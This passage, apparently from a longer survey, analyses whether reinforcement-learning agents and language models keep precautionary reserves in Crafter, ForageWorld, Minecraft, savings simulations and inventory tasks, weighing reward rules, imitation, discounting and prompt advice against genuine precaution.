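The best evidence of precaution by a learning agent in Crafter comes from a run in which Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, 50 times the usual number. The agent learned to build bridges and tunnels, block arrows with stones, and spend the night in caves, some of which it dug itself and closed with stones. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit, which Hafner interprets as a way "to ensure a reliable and steady food supply".

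This is a clear advance on the agents that planted and never ate. The agent spent time tending a field that would feed it only hundreds of steps later, in a world where nobody competed for the food. A plantation also can't be a by-product of clearing a path, as a pile of coal can. But Hafner gives no figures for how often the agent farmed, how many plants it kept or how hungry it was when it ate them, and other motives could have produced the same behaviour.

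One reason to plant extra saplings is reward. Collecting a sapling, planting it and eating the ripe plant are separate achievements, each worth 1. The first two need only one sapling, but the third needs a plant that survives for 300 steps. If each sapling independently has a one-in-three chance of surviving, an agent has a 33 per cent chance of earning the reward for eating with one sapling and an 87 per cent chance with five. The four extra saplings therefore add about 0.53 to its expected reward, even if the food itself has no value to it.

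These extra saplings would still be precautionary, because an agent that knew which sapling would survive would plant only that one. So an agent can pursue a fixed milestone and still take a precaution against an uncertain supply. But the milestone can't explain why an agent would keep tending its field after the first meal, since later meals earn no achievement.

Ordinary hunger could explain that. An agent that stays awake uses between 11 and 12 units of food in the 301 steps or so that a plant takes to ripen. Each plant supplies four units, so three plants are just enough to live on, and an agent that grows three is providing for a predictable need. Plants beyond the third give it a margin, but part of that margin may cover predictable losses. If creatures reliably trampled half of all saplings, an agent would have to plant six to end up with three. Only the saplings it planted because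 losses were unpredictable would be precautionary.

A third possibility is that DreamerV2 kept planting out of habit, because planting had once been rewarded and extra saplings carried no penalty. After a million steps, it was already planting in 84 per cent of episodes, long before it could have learned that plants were a source of food. Habit may explain the large number of saplings, but it less easily explains why the agent defended the plants and ate them. Removing the rewards for planting and eating could test this explanation.

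The human games show roughly how much food a field can contribute. Players ate at least one plant in eight games. The last column assumes that every cow provided its full six units of food and every plant its full four.

| Steps survived | Saplings planted | Plants eaten | Cows eaten | Share of food from plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,143 | 5 | 17 | 6 | 65% |
| 2,777 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 27% |
| 2,336 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 47% |
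| 2,280 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 20% |
| 1,997 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 44% |
| 1,733 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 27% |
| 1,655 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 17% |
| 765 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 12% |

In the longest of the 100 games, the player got about two-thirds of their food from five saplings. Seven of the eight games that lasted more than 1,500 steps appear in the table. Farming may have kept these players alive, but surviving longer also gave them more time to farm, since someone who dies after 280 steps has no time to harvest anything. Hafner divided the games into groups at random before publishing the counts, so we also can't tell whether several people farmed or only one or two.

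In seven of the eight games in the table, the player both planted more saplings and ate more plants than the achievements required, so the fields clearly served a purpose beyond earning them. But the counts don't include the ripe plants that players left standing while they weren't hungry, and those plants would be the reserve.

### Returning to food instead of storing it

An agent that knows where to find more food has less need to store any. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied this in ForageWorld, a single-agent world based on Craftax. Craftax is a version of Crafter that researchers can run in thousands of copies at once on graphics processors. In ForageWorld, cows appear at fixed places on a 96-by-96-cell map and wander outwards. If the agent eats the cows in one place, it has to go elsewhere until more arrive. Lakes never run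 out, and predators appear near the food.

The designers replaced Crafter's achievements with a reward for staying in good condition. At each step the agent receives

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)],

where the sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent with all four levels above 5 receives 0.5 per step, and it loses 0.2 for each level that falls below 5. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose this rule partly to encourage the agent to keep a buffer. The food in its body is therefore a poor test of precaution, because the agent would keep its level above 5 for the sake of the reward even if it knew exactly where and when it would find every cow.

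In maps it had never seen, a trained agent first explored in widening loops around its starting point, then began to go straight back to places where it had found food. Experienced agents ate about once every 95 steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed which places an agent chose to revisit and found that it preferred those where it had eaten less often and avoided those where it had met more predators.

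These agents had no list of food sites, so they had to remember the sites in the changing state of their neural networks. Networks without this kind of memory did much worse. The researchers also trained some agents to estimate their position relative to their starting point. Without this training, agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, where food is never far away.

Memory shortens the replacement delay, because an agent that remembers where cows are can walk straight to one instead of searching. It also makes the supply less uncertain. Both effects reduce the stock worth holding, so an agent that learns to remember food sites may store less than one that doesn't and still be just as well prepared.

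Learning the way to more food sites than an agent currently needs could itself be a precaution, in case its usual ones are empty. The agents in ForageWorld kept exploring after they had begun to revisit places, and most successful ones had covered most of the arena by the end of an episode. But they also had to keep moving because they were using up the food, so even an agent that knew exactly when each place would have cows again would have had to travel between several places.

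## Minecraft: a world where reserves can be stored

In Minecraft, an agent can carry meat and leave spare stone in a box, neither of which is possible in Crafter. A player who starts a survival game with nothing can soon carry bread or cooked meat, neither of which spoils, and can turn eight wooden planks into a chest for anything it doesn't want to carry. Keeping reserves requires little beyond the time spent gathering them and some of the limited inventory space. A solo player faces scripted monsters at night but no rivals.

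### Worn tools and lost inventories

In Minecraft, an iron pickaxe breaks after mining 250 blocks, and no weaker pickaxe can collect diamonds. Finding a diamond depends partly on luck. Suppose each block mined has a 1 in 250 chance of exposing one. One iron pickaxe will then be enough 63 per cent of the time, two will be enough 87 per cent of the time, and three 95 per cent. On average, the player will need about 1.6 pickaxes. If being one short is nine times as bad as having one left over, the best stock under the inventory rule is three. Nearly half of that stock is precautionary, since it exceeds the average need.

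Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that a player who dies drops everything it was carrying and reappears near where it first started. The dropped items vanish after a few minutes unless someone picks them up. Items in a chest stay there, so a player can protect part of its stock by storing it in one.

Reserves are less useful for common materials, which players can replace quickly. A player facing a tree can cut a log in about three seconds, and one log provides the four planks needed for a crafting table, the workbench for most recipes. The players Baker and colleagues hired made an average of 5.44 crafting tables an hour, probably because making a new one was easier than going back for the old one. Wood is harder to get at the bottom of a mine, so carrying a few spare logs makes more sense there than in a forest.

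### Rewards for reaching a diamond

Many of the best-known Minecraft agents date from before 2025. Their results are history now, but researchers still use similar tasks.

The MineRL diamond task comes from competitions in 2019, 2020 and 2021. As *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) describes it, an agent starts from scratch and collects rewards for milestones such as logs, planks, pickaxes and iron. The episode ends when the agent dies, obtains a diamond or has played for 15 minutes. An agent that obtains a diamond therefore has no further use for its other items.

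OpenAI's VPT, from 2022, was the first reported agent to craft a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues recorded people's keypresses as they played, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers a player's actions from video. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of internet videos, then trained an agent to imitate the players. They trained the agent further on the opening minutes of new games, and then by reinforcement learning over about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes.

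In that last stage, the agent received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, up to a cap. For example, it earned 1/8 for each log, but only for the first eight. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no cap, so the reward rule alone could explain why an agent would keep collecting them. The finished agent obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, a diamond in almost 20 per cent and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent.

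DreamerV3 is a successor to the agent that grew saplings in Crafter. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which uses the same settings, lists 12 milestones, from a log to a diamond, each worth a reward of 1. DreamerV3 earned an average of 9.1 in that comparison. An episode lasts at most 30 minutes and ends early if the player dies.

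*Voyager* (2023) introduced an agent that uses the language model GPT-4 instead of learning from rewards in the game. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes the agent's three parts. The first chooses the next task based on the surroundings and inventory, the second writes a program to carry it out, and the third checks the result. The prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond.

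Newer agents can do more, but most of their tests still set the goal in advance. Dreamer 4, the subject of *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned from a fixed set of recordings without playing the game. Half of its training sequences were drawn from those in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. *Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that another agent that learns a model of the game outperforms DreamerV3, again with a diamond as the target. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses ten milestones for mining a diamond and adds 14 for killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. In *StructAgent* (2026), an episode ends when the agent reaches its milestone, or after 10 to 15 minutes.

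| Agent or task | Training signal | What quantities earn | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL diamond task (2019–2021, history) | Milestone rewards, with human recordings available | Milestone rewards, added up over the episode | Up to 15 minutes |
| VPT, final stage (2022, history) | Imitation of people, then rewards | A reward per item up to a cap, except for diamonds and diamond pickaxes | 10 minutes |
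| DreamerV3 (2023, history) | Rewards only | 1 for each of 12 milestones | Up to 30 minutes |
| Voyager (2023, history) | None from the game | Nothing | Open-ended |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Recordings, including predicted rewards | Rewards for completing set tasks | 60 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon team (2026) | None from the game | Nothing | 27 hours |

The last row is a team of four language-model agents with a single written goal. No one seems to have published counts of what any of these agents held during a run, apart from some remarks about that team's supplies.

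Discounting weakens the reinforcement learners' reason to prepare even more than the short episodes do. VPT's discount factor was 0.999 per step, and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counted for about 30 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five minutes away for about 0.25 per cent. DreamerV3's factor was 0.997, so a reward one minute away counted for less than 3 per cent. Both agents could still learn long chains of actions because they earned rewards at nearly every stage. A spare log earns DreamerV3 nothing until it is needed, which may be too far in the future to affect the decision to collect it.

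### The materials for one diamond pickaxe

Finding a surplus requires knowing how much the recipes use. A log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks, so two sticks use one plank.

| Item | Materials | Planks used |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | 4 |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks | 1 |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestones | 0 |
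| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | 1 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | 1 |

The chain takes 11 planks (three logs, with one plank to spare), 11 cobblestones, three pieces of iron ore and three diamonds. One piece of coal is enough to smelt the iron. These are the minimum amounts if the player keeps its crafting table within reach and breaks no tools.

No paper reports the amounts an agent had gathered when it made the pickaxe, so a full comparison isn't possible. The closest substitute is VPT's reward rule, because Baker and colleagues based its caps on what they thought a person might gather for this task.

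| Material | Minimum for the pickaxe | Most that earned VPT a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 3 | 8 |
| Planks | 11 | 20 |
| Sticks | 8 | 16 |
| Cobblestones | 11 | 11 |
| Coal | 1 | 5 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 3 |
| Diamonds | 3 | No limit |

The caps for cobblestone and iron ore match the recipes exactly. Four of the five pieces of coal are for 16 torches, which also earned rewards. Wood has the clearest margin. Baker and colleagues estimated that everything on their list required 20 planks, which take five logs to make. They rewarded three more logs in case the agent ran out of fuel, sticks or crafting tables. These extra logs are a precautionary stock, but the designers chose it and rewarded the agent for collecting it.

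Even so, they report that the agent "rarely collects the additional logs". This is the most direct evidence about reserves from any of these agents, and it counts against precaution, but only weakly. The three extra logs were worth 0.375 in total, whereas all the items before the first diamond were worth 24. With ten minutes to play and such steep discounting, ignoring the logs may have been the right choice. The agent also learned to burn its old wooden pickaxe as fuel once it moved on to iron tools, which suggests that it used what it already had instead of fetching more.

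### Habits copied from people

Even if VPT had filled its inventory with wood, it would have been hard to say why, because an agent trained to imitate people may gather what they gather without having any of their reasons.

Some of the surplus can come from incomplete imitation. Before reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues gave one copy of the agent extra training on recordings of people building houses. The copy collected seven times as many logs as the original agent and 59 times as many planks. Since a log makes only four planks, the original can have turned no more than about one log in eight into planks, assuming that all the planks came from cut logs. It had learned to chop down trees but seldom made planks, which left it with a large surplus of logs that had nothing to do with uncertainty.

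People in the videos may also have been preparing for a much longer game. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let's play minecraft episode 1". A player filming the first episode of a series may expect to return to the same world for weeks, so the wood she sets aside in the first five minutes could be for a house in the third episode. An agent that copies her will gather the same wood even in a game that ends after ten minutes.

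Habits from shared servers are a more serious problem here, because an agent that learned them could stockpile against rivals it doesn't have. On a shared server, other players may cut down the nearest trees or empty an unguarded chest. Suppose that people who learned to play there keep 30 logs, people who learned alone keep 10, and a fifth of the videos come from the first group. An agent that reproduced the average would keep 14 logs, four more than if it had learned only from the second group.

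Baker and colleagues preferred single-player videos and, where a title and description were available, rejected those containing the word "multiplayer". This would remove many recordings of shared games, but not solo recordings by players who kept habits they had learned on shared servers.

Such habits may survive reinforcement learning even if they don't earn the most reward, because VPT's training included a penalty for departing from the imitating agent's behaviour. Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to act as that earlier version would wherever it saw no difference in value between its options, as when a reserve does not affect reward. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 per cent after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, so it was still about 0.027 at the end. Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, so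 removing it is not a simple remedy.

The agent's foresight may also be copied from people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that human players consider long-term goals, for example by not leaving behind a crafting table they will need later. VPT learned to return to crafting tables it had placed, which looks like planning for a future need, but many of the people it imitated had presumably done the same.

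Whether a stock counts as precautionary depends partly on where the habit of hoarding came from. A squirrel hoards by instinct, without calculating the odds of a hard winter, but its store still protects it, and hoarding helped its ancestors survive similar winters. The imitating agent has a habit that suited other players, who faced different shortages and perhaps rivals. The case for calling its stock precautionary would be better if training by reward had preserved or strengthened the habit because it helped the agent through shortages of its own. There is no sign of this in VPT, which rarely took the spare logs after such training even though they earned a small reward.

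### Advice in words

Words can change how much an agent gathers even when its needs stay the same. Baker and colleagues trained another version of VPT on the commentary that accompanies many videos, then gave it short sentences and let it play for five minutes at a time. It collected significantly more oak logs when given "I'm going to chop wood" than when given the other sentences.

Some agents that run on language models receive direct advice in their prompts about how much to gather. *S-Agents* (2024) studies teams of such agents, using a prompt that asks them to "collect more than one at a time" when they gather logs or stone. It also says they needn't gather something if they already have more than the required amount. An agent that returned with five logs for a two-log task, or stopped at five, could simply be following these instructions.

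Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. *OmniJARVIS* (2024) includes a prompt for generating an agent's reasoning. In its example, a player has 20 logs and eight sticks, and the sample reasoning is that the player has enough logs to craft a wooden axe. An axe takes three planks and two sticks, so one log would have been enough. *OmniJARVIS* also includes a generated instruction to store items in chests and gather wood, ores and food for survival. *MineNPC-Task* (2026), a set of Minecraft tasks for agents with memory, has separate stores for wood, building blocks and pickaxes. Agents that learn from material like this can learn to keep a well-stocked base without ever having run short.

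Sometimes researchers decide what the reserve will be. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023) describes a language-model agent that built a shelter with farmland to "provide enough food". The farm resembles the plantations in Crafter, but it was one of four constructions the researchers presented as necessary for survival and exploration. In *EviCraft* (2026), agents start some stages with an inventory the researchers chose. For opening the portal to the dragon's world, they receive 24 ender pearls and 24 portions of blaze powder. The portal takes up to 12 eyes, each made from one pearl and one portion of powder, so the agent begins with at least twice what it needs.

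In the strongest recent run, the agents received less specific advice. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of Google's model the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. The instructions contained no strategy for the game and didn't mention chests. The agents wrote programs to control their characters and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

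After about five and a half hours, the four players had collected 15 pearls and stored them in a shared chest. They later needed 12 eyes, each made with one pearl, for the portal, and one player threw two more to locate it. If neither of those could be used again, 14 of the 15 pearls met needs that an experienced player would have foreseen. The team had also built low shelters where endermen, which drop pearls, came to them, so collecting an extra pearl may have taken very little effort. A shared chest is also useful for passing items between teammates.

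The players died 605 times before they won, about once every 11 minutes each, so they had good reason to protect their supplies. One burned to death carrying 12 portions of blaze powder, and a monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. The team posted rules for avoiding such losses, but one player later drowned while carrying all 12 finished eyes. A teammate recovered them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. Dividing the eyes among several players would have exposed fewer of them to a single death. At least in this case, the agents were better at recovering from losses than at spreading the risk beforehand.

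Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, so its use of chests may come from players' guides. Following a guide doesn't rule out precaution, because a person who reads that miners should carry a spare pickaxe may understand the reason and act on it. If the model gave a sensible reason for its reserve, it could have learned that reason from the same guide. Taking fewer spares when it knew the diamonds were close would be better evidence of understanding.

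These four agents worked together, so they weren't solitary either. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon, using 37 high-level tools for playing the game. The project has published data from the run, which may show what the agent carried and stored. Counting those items would settle whether it kept a surplus, but wouldn't remove the influence of human advice.

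### What an agent could learn alone

DreamerV3 avoids these problems. It had no human recordings to imitate, no written advice and no rivals, so if it kept a reserve, it would have learned to do so from its own experience and rewards. Its task gave it little reason to keep one. Death ended the episode, so the agent never had to start again with an empty inventory and could not have used a chest at home to replace what it lost. It also had no use for leftover materials after reaching the last milestone.

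The agent could break its iron pickaxe before it found a diamond. An agent that regularly smelted six iron ingots instead of three and took the extra iron and sticks underground would be a promising case of precautionary stockpiling, since the second pickaxe would earn no reward of its own. Researchers would still have to rule out that it collected more ore simply because it came across more. Hafner and colleagues report which items their agents discovered, but not how many they kept. Counting them would take little extra work, because the MineRL task already gives the agent its inventory as numbers.

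## Learning agents and language models facing random needs

Minecraft agents carry dozens of kinds of items, and researchers rarely count them. Savings and shop inventories are easier to measure because each is a single number. Economists and inventory researchers have simulated agents that manage such a stock without competitors, while their income or the demand for their goods varies at random. In some of these simulations, researchers can calculate the best stock and check whether an agent holds too little or too much.

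### Why precaution is hard to learn

Discounting can make a distant shortage almost irrelevant. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss 500 steps away counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, of its size. The last column of the table shows how large a guaranteed loss at that distance must be before preventing it is worth one unit of effort today.

| Discount factor per step | Weight of a loss 100 steps away | Weight of a loss 500 steps away | Loss 500 steps away that justifies one unit of effort |
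|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 152 |
| 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

If the chance of a shortage is only 1 in 20, the figures in the last column become 20 times as large. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss would then have to be about 3,000 times the effort.

Rare shortages are hard to learn from even without discounting. Suppose that storing a spare log costs the gatherer 1 unit each winter, and that without it she loses 30 units in one winter out of 20. Her average loss without the log is 1.5 units per winter, so she should store it. But her losses without it have a standard deviation of about 6.5 units, so she would have to go without the log for nearly 700 winters before the 0.5-unit advantage of storing it was twice the standard error of her average loss. If she went without it for only 20 winters, there is a 36 per cent chance that she would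 never need it.

A good stock also makes its benefit hard to see. A gatherer who always keeps the spare log does the extra work of storing it every winter but never experiences the shortage it prevents. If she learns only from what happens to her, she may gradually stop storing it and start again after the next bad storm.

The problem is easier in models of saving and inventory because each step is a day, a quarter or a year, so a shortage can follow within a few steps of the decision that caused it.

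### Savers who have been out of work

In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2026) simulated 50 consumers for 50 quarters. Each consumer receives 1 unit a quarter while employed and about 0.47 while unemployed, and can save at a fixed interest rate but can't borrow. An employed consumer has a 6 per cent chance of being unemployed in the next quarter, and an unemployed one has a 61 per cent chance of staying unemployed. The consumers don't affect or observe each other.

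They are also impatient and, because their utility is logarithmic, prudent, so the risk of unemployment is their main reason to keep any savings.

Each consumer has a neural network that estimates what its future is worth at every level of savings. The consumer spends the amount that maximises today's utility plus this estimated future value. It then learns whether it has a job in the next quarter and corrects the estimate. If it loses its job, its future is worth less than the network had estimated, so the estimate falls. The correction is largest near the consumer's current savings and smaller further away.

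Suppose the network's estimate of future value is 100 with 1 unit of savings and 102 with 2 units. The consumer has about 1 unit when it loses its job, and the correction lowers the first estimate by 1 to 99 and the second by 0.6 to 101.4. The second unit of savings now appears to be worth 2.4 instead of 2, so the consumer spends less and saves more, although it has never calculated its chance of losing a job.

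Kaplowitz gave two consumers the same savings, then kept one unemployed and the other employed for four quarters. The unemployed consumer learned to spend less when its savings were low, but spent more than the best policy allows when they were high. The employed consumer learned to spend more than the best policy allows at every level of savings. An agent can therefore learn to drop a precaution after a run of good luck, which is a common danger when shortages are rare. In this model, for example, an employed consumer has a 78 per cent chance of keeping its job for the next four quarters.

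Over the full simulation, Kaplowitz measured past unemployment with an index from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to recent quarters but leaves out the last two. Consumers who had experienced more unemployment spent less than others with the same current income and savings. The coefficient on the index was −0.0378, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.052 to −0.024. Malmendier and Shen found a coefficient of −0.280 for American households, more than seven times as large, though their data cover two-year periods instead of quarters.

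These results show that an agent without rivals can save more after bad experiences, but not that it can learn precaution from nothing. Before the simulation began, Kaplowitz trained every network to match the best policy, which already includes saving for unemployment. The 50 quarters of learning then made the consumers' decisions slightly worse on average, because they ended up spending more than they would under the best policy. This overspending mostly disappeared in one longer run of 240 quarters. So the model shows how experience disturbs precaution that an agent already has, and suggests that the precaution can survive.

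Kaplowitz also compared the learners with a consumer that overestimates the risk of unemployment by about half and then plans perfectly. This pessimist spends less at every level of savings and a smaller share of any windfall. The learners in the simulation spent a large share of a windfall, 50 per cent if they had started with low savings and 34 per cent if they had started with high savings. This is because unemployment makes an extra unit more valuable near the consumer's current savings but also makes that value fall faster as savings grow, so the learner becomes keener to have a small reserve without wanting a large one.

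### Starting without a reserve policy

*Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hill, Bardoscia and Turrell, 2021) describes an experiment on "precautionary savings" in which the network doesn't start from the solution. A single household lives for 20 periods and chooses how much to work and spend. Its wage is 1 for the first half of its life and 0.5 for the second. After about 25 rounds of training, the household's spending was within about 1 per cent of the exact solution.

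But the household anticipates the wage cut, and nothing in its life is random. If it worked a fixed amount and didn't discount the future, it would earn 1 unit in each of the first ten periods and half a unit in each of the last ten. It would spend 0.75 units in every period and have 2.5 units saved by the middle of its life, all of it known-need stock. Hill and colleagues use "precautionary" for preparing for any bad change, but their experiment tests only whether a network can learn to prepare for a foreseeable one.

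*An Economy of Neural Networks* (Kuriksha, 2021) provides a better test because its agents have random incomes. Each agent lives for 100 years and can save but not borrow. A rational parent makes the agent's decisions for the first 20 years, after which the agent inherits the parent's wealth and decides for itself. The agent's network starts with the rule of keeping savings at their present level and spending the rest. This rule contains no precaution, because an agent with no savings would never start saving under it. Wages and the interest rate are fixed, so no agent's saving affects what another can earn.

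The agents learn by reviewing years they remember and checking whether they should have saved more. In this model, the marginal utility of consumption is 1/x² when an agent consumes x units. Suppose an agent consumed 10 units one year and 5 the next. Another unit would have been worth 0.01 in the first year and 0.04 in the second, so the agent adjusts its rule towards saving more. Interest and discounting nearly cancel out, so the strength of the adjustment is roughly the difference, 0.03. If consumption had instead risen from 10 units to 15, the agent would adjust towards saving less, with a strength of only about 0.006.

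Bad years therefore change the rule much more than good ones. An agent can become prudent this way without knowing the odds, if it remembers enough years and future years resemble them.

Kuriksha compared two kinds of learner with an agent that follows the best policy. In the table, an agent with less than two months' wages saved counts as having almost no savings.

| | Weaker learner | Stronger learner | Best policy |
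|---|---|---|---|
| Learning steps per year | 50 | 200 | |
| Years remembered | 50 | 100 | |
| Share of artificial experiences | 25% | 50% | |
| Agents with almost no savings | 15.7% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Of these, share with almost none two years later | 90% | 69% | 51% |
| Extra consumption needed to make up for mistakes | 13.6% | 4.3% | |

The artificial experiences are random combinations of wealth and income that the agent has not lived through. Kuriksha found that learning very often failed without them. An agent's own memories mostly come from a narrow range of wealth, so it learns little from them about other situations. Kuriksha suggests that the artificial experiences could come from friends or from imagining other situations. A solitary agent has no friends, so it would have to imagine these situations or explore them.

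Some agents became trapped with no savings. Their networks output negative savings, which the ban on borrowing turned into zero. Small changes to the network then made no difference to what the agent did, so it had nothing to learn from and kept entering bad years with nothing saved.

The stronger learners ended up with nearly the same distribution of wealth as agents following the best policy. But they inherited their wealth from parents who followed that policy, and their starting rule would have kept the distribution unchanged, which weakens the similarity as evidence of learning. The rules they learned are better evidence. In Kuriksha's examples, the successful agents learned to save less as they became richer, although they had started with a rule that kept savings constant at every level of wealth. They had learned something like a target stock without being rewarded for holding savings.

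It is still unclear how much of that stock was precautionary. Income in this model gradually returns to normal, so an agent that earns 35 per cent above normal this year can expect to earn about 20 per cent above normal next year. Some of what it saves in a good year is for a decline it can foresee. Kuriksha doesn't compare these agents with ones that know the same fluctuations in advance, so we can't tell from the results how much of the saving was for foreseeable declines and how much was precautionary.

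### Networks that place orders

Gijsbrechts and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train networks to manage inventories, with a separate network for each problem. In some problems, customers arrive at random and leave if the shelf is empty, and in others the manager can choose between two suppliers.

In Crafter and Minecraft, it is hard to rule out that an agent keeps spare units because the reward rule rewards it for having them. These tasks do rule that out, because a network that manages inventory is charged a holding cost for each unit and earns nothing for having it. Its orders also take effect soon enough that discounting matters little. If an order takes four periods to arrive and the discount factor is 0.99, a shortage at that time still counts for about 96 per cent of its full size.

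Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, uses 34 of these inventory problems as a test (OR stands for operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions). The best earlier methods Baek lists for them are exact calculations and tuned rules, not trained networks. The comparison covers costs but not stock levels. A network with low costs must keep some extra stock in problems where shortages are expensive, but costs alone don't show whether it would keep less if demand became more predictable.

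### Language models as newsvendors

A language model has already been trained on text about inventories before it is given an inventory task, so it may be able to state the right formula without having learned from shortages of its own. It may also fail to apply a formula it can state.

Zhao and colleagues had five language models play 20 rounds of the newsvendor problem, the single-period case of the inventory rule. One version of the instructions asked for the highest expected profit, and the other described the same problem in terms of losses. In the high-margin rounds, a missed sale costs more than an unsold newspaper, so the seller should normally order more than the average demand.

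Zhao and colleagues measured how much of this margin each model left out. Their anchoring factor α comes from

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

At a factor of 0, the model orders the best amount. At 1, it orders the average need, with no margin, and above 1 it orders less than the average. The table applies these factors to the earlier example of a need between 0 and 10 units, where the average is 5 and the best stock is 9.

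| Model | Anchoring factor | Equivalent stock in the example | Precautionary part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | About 0 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.7 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reflect | 0.255 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

GPT-4o ordered no precautionary stock in one version of the task and very little in the other, where its factor was 0.925. Qwen more than doubled its margin when a new prompt encouraged slower, more deliberate thinking. The demand and the costs had not changed, so Qwen was already capable of better orders than its first ones.

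The same five models also managed an inventory over many periods, with random demand and random delivery times. Unsold units carried over, and customers who found none in stock waited for the next delivery.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of average demand | Periods with a shortage | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
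| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

Qwen held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 but ran short about as often, so most of its extra stock gave it no protection. It probably had too much at some times and too little at others. Zhao and colleagues describe Qwen and GPT-4o as overestimating the uncertainty and ordering too much. But GPT-4o kept almost no margin in the newsvendor task, where a model that generally overestimated uncertainty would have kept a large one. GPT-4o's high stock in the longer task may instead come from poorly timed orders.

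All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures say little about how current models would order.

### When shortages become more expensive

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,320 inventory problems. In 600 of them, demand came from real H&M clothing sales. The other 720 used invented demand that was steady, seasonal, rising, falling or subject to sudden shifts. In each problem, the model managed one product with no competitors. It saw past demand and, in some problems, a product description and dates. It could also leave itself short notes from one period to the next.

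Orders arrived at once in one group of problems and after four periods in another. In a third group, each order was equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive. The researchers also varied the cost of a missed sale relative to that of carrying a leftover unit for one period, so one can check whether a model becomes more cautious when shortages become more expensive.

The next table shows the share of periods in which each manager had stock left over. The standard formula sets a target from the average and standard deviation of past demand, the expected delivery time and the two costs. Baek and colleagues also showed the formula's recommendation to Gemini 3 Flash, which could follow or ignore it.

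| Cost of a missed sale relative to a leftover unit | Standard formula | Gemini 3 Flash with the formula's advice | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47% | 67% | 74% |
| 4 to 1 | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| 19 to 1 | 60% | 74% | 76% |

Making a missed sale 19 times as costly relative to a leftover unit increased Gemini's share by less than 3 percentage points, compared with nearly 13 for the formula. Baek and colleagues warn that delivery delays prevent these shares from matching the ideal ones exactly, so the change along each column is more informative than the level. Gemini usually had units left over, but raising the relative cost of a shortage barely changed how often this happened.

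A stock that hardly responds to shortage cost is poor evidence of precaution. Gemini may have followed a general idea that shops should keep their shelves full. It may also have lost track of its orders, since Baek and colleagues found that language models sometimes have trouble tracking them when deliveries are slow. Suppose the target is 50 units, with 10 in the shop and 40 on the way. A model that overlooks the delivery and orders 40 more will end up with a large surplus unrelated to uncertainty.

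The models also tended to treat random variation as a pattern. When demand varied around a constant average, Gemini earned 65 per cent of the highest possible profit, compared with 80 per cent for the formula. This case most clearly isolates precautionary stockpiling, because the manager has no change to predict and only needs to choose a suitable margin. When average demand rose steadily, Gemini earned 75 per cent and the formula 63 per cent. Gemini was better at updating its forecast than at allowing for forecast errors.

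Gemini also earned more than the formula in the problems where a quarter of the orders never arrived, making 35 per cent of the highest conceivable profit compared with 15 per cent. The formula was based on the assumption that every order would arrive, while Gemini could infer that an order had been lost and place another. Like the Gemini team in Minecraft, it recovered from losses rather than preparing for them.

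### Knowing the rule and following it

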